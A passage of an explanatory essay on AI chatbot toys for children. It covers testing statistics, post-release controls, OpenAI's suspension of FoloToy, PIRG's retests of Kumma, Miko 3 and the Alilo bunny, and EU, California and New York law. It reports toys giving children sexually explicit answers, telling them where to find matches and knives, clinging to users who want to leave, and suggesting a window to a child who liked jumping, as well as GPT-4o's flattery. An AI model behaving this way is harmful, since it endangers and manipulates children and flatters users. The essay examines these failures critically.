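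Another weakness of replay for toys is that it tests one new reply at a time, after a conversation that the old model helped to write. If a new toy's own replies gradually lead a child towards an unsuitable subject, replaying the old toy's conversations will not show it. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from testing several turns, but its users were not small children.

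A company could instead run a trial with families before launch, and the Cambridge researchers urge makers to test their toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists. Parents would have to agree to recordings, which worried many in the Cambridge study. If 50 families each hold 20 conversations a day for a month, and the company finds no fault in those 30,000 conversations, the rule of three puts the fault rate below 0.01 per cent. But some faults depend on the household, such as a second language, a noisy kitchen or an older brother who likes to provoke the toy. For these faults the sample size is only 50, and by the same rule up to 6 per cent of families could have a fault that did not appear in the trial.

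## What makers and the law do after release

A month's trial with 50 families can miss a fault, so a maker also needs ways to limit or repair what its product does in people's homes. No single control works against every mechanism, and each has drawbacks.

| Control | Works against | Leaves untouched | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Replies that nobody has read | Misheard words; approved lines that misfire | Free conversation |
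| Short memory | Drift, and its return in later sessions | Bad answers to a single question | The toy forgets the child |
| Session limit | Risk that rises during a conversation | Constant risk; saved memory | Games and stories stop halfway |
| Staged release | New faults in an update | Rare faults, and faults that need many devices | Delay |
| Monitoring | Faults that no tester thought of | Faults that nobody recognises | Privacy and staff time |
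| Rollback | Faults that came with an update | Older faults; saved memory | The update's improvements |
| Chatbot switch | Everything the language model says | Cameras, microphones and planned content | The feature many families paid for |

### Limits on speech, memory and time

A fixed script removes the most risk, although approved lines can still be tactless, as happened with Hello Barbie. Some makers try a compromise between scripted and free replies. Subodha Kumar of Temple University told CNN (Bacon) that Kumma used a full language model to reply freely, while other toys may combine a model with programmed limits.

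A short memory helps only with faults that build up over time. In 2025 Miko 3 remembered almost nothing, but it still took only a single question for it to tell a tester where matches might be. Children also notice when a toy forgets, as the ToyTalk workshops showed.

Session limits have begun to appear in law as well as in products such as Sunny and, in 2023, Bing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) summarises a 2025 California law that requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. The Alilo bunny's safeguards weakened after about 20 minutes, which could be well before the first reminder. A reminder also does not clear the conversation from the context window.

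California went further in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026), the law limits the time young users can spend on AI platforms. The limit reduces their exposure to any fault, but it stops drift only if the software starts afresh when the child returns.

### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

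In a staged release, a company gives an update to a small group first and extends it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an update to a talking bear causes a fault in one conversation in 10,000, and the bears hold 100,000 conversations a day in total. If 1 per cent of the bears get the update, the company should expect three faulty conversations in a month, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. A full release would produce about 300 in the same month.

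The company also has to notice the fault. If it detects only one bad conversation in five, its chance of finding the fault in that month falls to 45 per cent. Releasing to a small first group can also miss a fault that depends on how many units are in use, like the honking in Waymo's car park.

Monitoring means that people or software examine what children say at home. Curio told KTVU that it keeps transcripts for 90 days for quality and safety checks and deletes them sooner on request (*Experts warn against AI toys for kids*). Olli, which builds AI into toys, alerts parents when its software detects inappropriate words, according to Newsmax. Adam's Law will require operators to notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026).

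Alerts of this kind are mostly false when real problems are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is unsuitable, and the software catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 conversations, it will raise nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A family that has 20 conversations a day will get a false alert every five days and a correct one about every 18 months, so many parents will stop reading them. An alert based on words would also miss Gabbo's reply to "I love you", which contained no unsuitable words.

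Rollback means restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. The damage from a faulty update depends on more than the speed of the rollback:

bad conversations = bad conversations a day × (days to notice + days to restore)

If an update causes 100 bad conversations a day, and the company takes ten days to notice and one more day to restore the old version, families will have 1,100 of them. Restoring the old version twice as fast would prevent 50, while noticing the problem twice as fast would prevent 500.

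A rollback can also be incomplete or impossible. If a toy saved the note "user prefers frank answers" while the faulty version was running, the restored version will still read that note. If the supplier has retired the old model, the toy company cannot go back to it. Toy makers have published very little about staged releases or rollbacks, so it is hard to say how many use either.

### A switch for the chatbot

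In February 2026 Miko, which makes the Miko 3 robot, announced a switch in its parents' app that turns off open-ended conversation (Miko, 2026). With conversation off, the robot can still read stories, dance, play music and run mathematics quizzes. This makes it roughly like Hello Barbie, whose makers knew everything it could say.

The switch removes drift, invented answers and the language model's unwanted abilities. The camera has a separate control. Robots sold in future will have the chatbot off until a parent turns it on, but existing owners have to find the setting and turn it off. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 robots, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. If all of them were in use and had the chatbot, and one owner in ten switched it off, 630,000 would still have it on.

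### OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy

A model supplier has a stronger means of control than any toy company because it can cut off the model. PIRG published its report on Kumma and other toys on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later without disclosing the terms, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that FoloToy had broken its policies, which forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise minors (carried by The Star as *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills*).

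FoloToy's chief executive told CNN on 19 November that the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI products from its website and was auditing their safety. By 27 November the bear was back on sale, according to an AFP photo caption in The Star. Bacon reports that the company attributed the bear's return to "a rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules".

Two weeks allows limited testing. Suppose five people each hold 15 half-hour conversations a day with the bear for ten working days, and find no fault in any of the 750. By the rule of three, up to 0.4 per cent of such conversations could still go wrong, which is four a day if families hold 1,000 a day. FoloToy also moved to a newer OpenAI model, which suggests that OpenAI restored its access.

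When an AI company suspends one toy maker, other toy makers can keep using the same model. Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes a March 2026 report in which PIRG found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models. PIRG also built simulated teddy bears on three major AI platforms in under 15 minutes, with minimal vetting. R.J. Cross told KERO that AI companies should check the developers who put their models into toys, which would happen before a sale rather than after a scandal.

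A supplier may not know that a toy uses its model. Alilo states on its bunny's box that the toy runs on GPT-4o mini, but in December 2025 OpenAI told Ars Technica that it was still investigating whether Alilo was using its service. Miko engineers told WSB-TV that the Miko Mini's model was designed from scratch, while Gadget Review lists Miko robots among the toys using Google's Gemini. The two accounts may refer to different robots or different times, but an outsider could not tell which supplier would stop the toy from talking if it suspended access to its model.

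### Repairs and retests

PIRG's 2026 tests are a rare comparison of the same products before and after public criticism. Daily Voice reported on 23 November 2026 that Kumma now cut off inappropriate talk even in long conversations. Miko 3 had sometimes suggested another activity when it was switched off, but Cross told KERO that it was no longer clingy when a user left. The Alilo bunny failed for the second year, giving sexually explicit answers and suggesting where to find dangerous objects.

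| Toy | Failure in 2025 | Known change | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Explicit talk, dangerous advice | New model, revised safeguards | Ended inappropriate talk |
| Miko 3 | Clinginess, location of matches | Chatbot switch | No longer clingy |
| Alilo bunny | Explicit talk | None announced | Explicit talk again |

The improvements may be narrower than this table suggests. Nina Harbison of PIRG's Maryland branch said that all seven toys in the 2026 tests told testers where to find potentially dangerous things such as matches, knives, bleach and batteries, according to *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. The seven included Kumma and Miko 3. FoloToy may therefore have fixed the behaviour that made headlines but not everything PIRG found.

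Other tests of Miko 3 were less favourable. Common Sense Media examined it and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published in January. The organisation's Robbie Torney told KTVU that more than a quarter of the outputs included inappropriate content. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later cited a test in which Miko 3 suggested a window or a roof to a researcher who had said they liked jumping off high things. FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* does not date that test, so the test may predate the robot's repairs.

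Three toys are too few to show how often repairs work. Two improvements out of three would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent, even if the toys were a random sample. They were not, because PIRG had drawn attention to each of them, and a company in the news has more reason to make repairs than one whose toys nobody has tested.

A toy can also pass a later test by chance and appear to have been repaired. If an unchanged toy gives an explicit answer in half of all long conversations, and testers hold two such conversations each year, it has a one in four chance of passing the second year's test. The Alilo bunny's two different answers about matches show how easily this could happen.

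Kumma probably did improve, since it had readily given explicit answers in 2025. The cause is less certain because FoloToy changed the language model and the safeguards at about the same time. The improvement might have come mostly from OpenAI's work on its newer model. FoloToy could find out by testing the old safeguards with the new model and the new safeguards with the old one, if it still has access to both models. The answer would help other makers, who may all be able to use a better model but cannot use FoloToy's safeguards.

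### How European law treats change after sale

Danny Katz of PIRG told Denver7 that what these toys say to children is "not necessarily illegal" in the United States. The European Union has more detailed rules, some of which explicitly mention changes after sale.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness means the ability to learn and change during use. Because of the word "may", the definition also covers an AI toy bear whose weights never change.

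The Act's stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. If such a system continues to learn after sale, its maker must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops, but researchers also use the term for behaviour that is hardly bias in the ordinary sense, such as Meta's chatbot saying goodbye too often after it was trained on heart reactions.

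Makers of high-risk systems must also monitor them throughout their lifetime. A system needs a new assessment if its maker changes it in a way not planned for in the original safety assessment and the change affects whether it complies with the Act. Changes that come from the system's own learning don't require a new assessment if the maker described and assessed them in advance. This rule suits acquired behaviour better than latent behaviour, which can appear in a product that has not changed.

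A talking bear may not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. AI in a toy is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and toy law also requires an outside body to assess the toy before sale. Many toy makers can assess their own products when they follow recognised standards. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products such as toys until 2 August 2028.

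Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age and distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a maker could break it with a toy that pressures children to keep playing, even if the maker never intended that behaviour. But the threshold for significant harm is high, and a toy that suggests one more game would seldom reach it.

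#### Liability for a product that learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) sets clearer rules for families whose child is injured. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

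Suppose a family in France buys a talking toy bear in January 2027. In March the company remotely replaces the bear's language model, and in April the bear tells a five-year-old how to light a match. The child follows the instructions and is burned.

Under the 1985 directive, the company could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the bear on the market. The new directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety. It therefore matters much less now whether the bear's behaviour was latent in January or acquired in March.

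The company might argue instead that nobody could have discovered the defect. That defence depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, including knowledge gained while the company still controlled the product, and not on what its own staff knew. The argument would be weak because PIRG and others have published many examples of toys discussing matches. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit similarly describes the unpredictability of generative AI as foreseeable, and doubts that "we didn't expect it to say that" will work as a defence with American regulators.

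A family would find it hard to prove what happened inside the bear. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least likely. A maker that deletes transcripts after 90 days may no longer have the most useful evidence, although keeping them longer would leave families with less privacy.

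If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can claim against the importer and, in some circumstances, the company that stored and posted the bear or the shop that sold it. This would help when nobody can find the maker, as happened with one toy in the BBC's tests, though the directive does not apply in Britain.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A family has no claim if a toy upsets a child without causing a recognised condition, or if it merely flatters, misremembers or talks constantly about goblins. The risk of paying damages therefore gives makers little reason to fix most of the unplanned behaviour that families encounter.

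The EU's Toy Safety Regulation (2025/2509) aims to prevent harm by requiring makers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health, as well as physical and chemical hazards. It applies from 1 August 2030, and the 2009 directive it replaces remains in effect until then. The British government has also consulted on adapting toy safety rules to AI and other new technologies. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

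### Bans in California and New York

California's SB 867 bans making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) repeals the ban on 1 January 2031 but gives no starting date. Ordinary California laws of this kind take effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day wait, so the ban starts on 1 January 2027.

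The law defines a toy as a physical product for use in play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Moflin does not speak, so it falls outside this definition even if it acquires new habits. The law also exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

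The definition depends partly on whether a toy can sustain a relationship, but a toy can go wrong without doing so. The GoLabs panda can resume a conversation after a month and seems clearly covered. The maker of a toy that forgets everything when switched off might argue that it cannot sustain a relationship, yet the Alilo bunny reached explicit subjects within a single conversation. The definition can also be too broad, because, read literally, a Miko robot sold with its chatbot turned off still includes one.

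Enforcement depends on people who can show that a violation injured them. They can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and ask a court to stop the violation. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a toy broke the law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text contains no such condition.

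New York followed in late November. Its five-year ban starts on 22 February 2027 and covers toys for children aged 12 and under, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*. It too targets toys that imitate a continuing human relationship, and its examples include remembering earlier conversations and asking about the user's feelings. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation, though FOX 5 NY reports that officials had not made clear whether they would inspect shops.

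### Should sales wait for proof of safety?

On 23 November 2026, more than 150 child-safety organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, asking them to suspend sales of chatbot toys marketed to children until independent tests had shown the toys to be safe. Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against harmful products and marketing aimed at children, helped lead the letter. The signatories also wanted warnings and refunds for families who had already bought the toys, according to IBTimes UK. PIRG made a milder request for retailers to slow sales until safeguards were adequate.

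Amazon had removed most AI toys from its American site by early December, and now requires brands to get approval before selling new ones. The brands it removed included Miko, despite its repairs, and Curio, even though its toy Grok had the strongest safeguards in PIRG's 2025 tests. eBay said it continually evaluates its policies, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*.

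Supporters of a pause argue that children should not be the ones harmed while faults are being found. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's ban, said in a news release reported by KTVU that children "cannot be used as lab rats for Big Tech". A small child can't consent to a trial, may not recognise a bad answer and is unlikely to report one. Children Now, which sponsored the bill, also argued that children tend to trust a talking machine and follow its advice even when the advice is wrong.

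Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues against the ban because it treats a toy with good filters and parental controls the same as one with none, so makers have no reason to compete on safety. It adds that legislators will still have to write rules when the ban expires, with less information from manufacturers than they might have had. The foundation also objected that the bill could cover educational software for anyone under 18. The legislature later lowered the age to 16 and limited the ban to physical products, which partly addressed this objection.

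The Toy Association, an industry group, opposes bans and prefers studies of the toys' safety. But Paul Clarke, founder of the British company Play Tech AI, said that some products in development were unsafe and that manufacturers needed clearer rules, according to IBTimes UK.

Experience with chatbots partly supports gradual release. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, but users exposed it within days, and a family can put a toy in situations that no tester would think of. No laboratory can prove that a toy will never fail, so a demand for proof amounts to a permanent ban unless it includes an acceptable failure rate.

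Gradual release works only if the maker watches for faults and repairs them. OpenAI had engineers studying its users' reactions, but the BBC could not find the maker of one toy it tested, and the Alilo bunny failed again a year after PIRG publicised its first failure. The case for gradual release is therefore much stronger for a company with a record of repairs than for the whole market.

Whether a staged release is appropriate also depends on how serious the fault is. In the staged release example, three families had a bad conversation before the company found the fault. That may be acceptable if the bear recites its guidelines to an affectionate child, but not if it suggests jumping out of a window. Makers and independent testers can already name the most serious faults and test for them before sale, using software that plays the child in long conversations. Staged release makes more sense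 for milder faults that nobody has thought of.

Amazon's approval scheme could combine the two approaches, because a maker that improves its toy can apply to sell it again. The scheme's value will depend on what Amazon tests and whether it retests a toy when the maker changes the model. California's ban gives makers no comparable way to resume sales before 2031, and it does not require anyone to study the toys or write a standard in the meantime. The EU's toy regulation will have applied for only five months when the ban expires.
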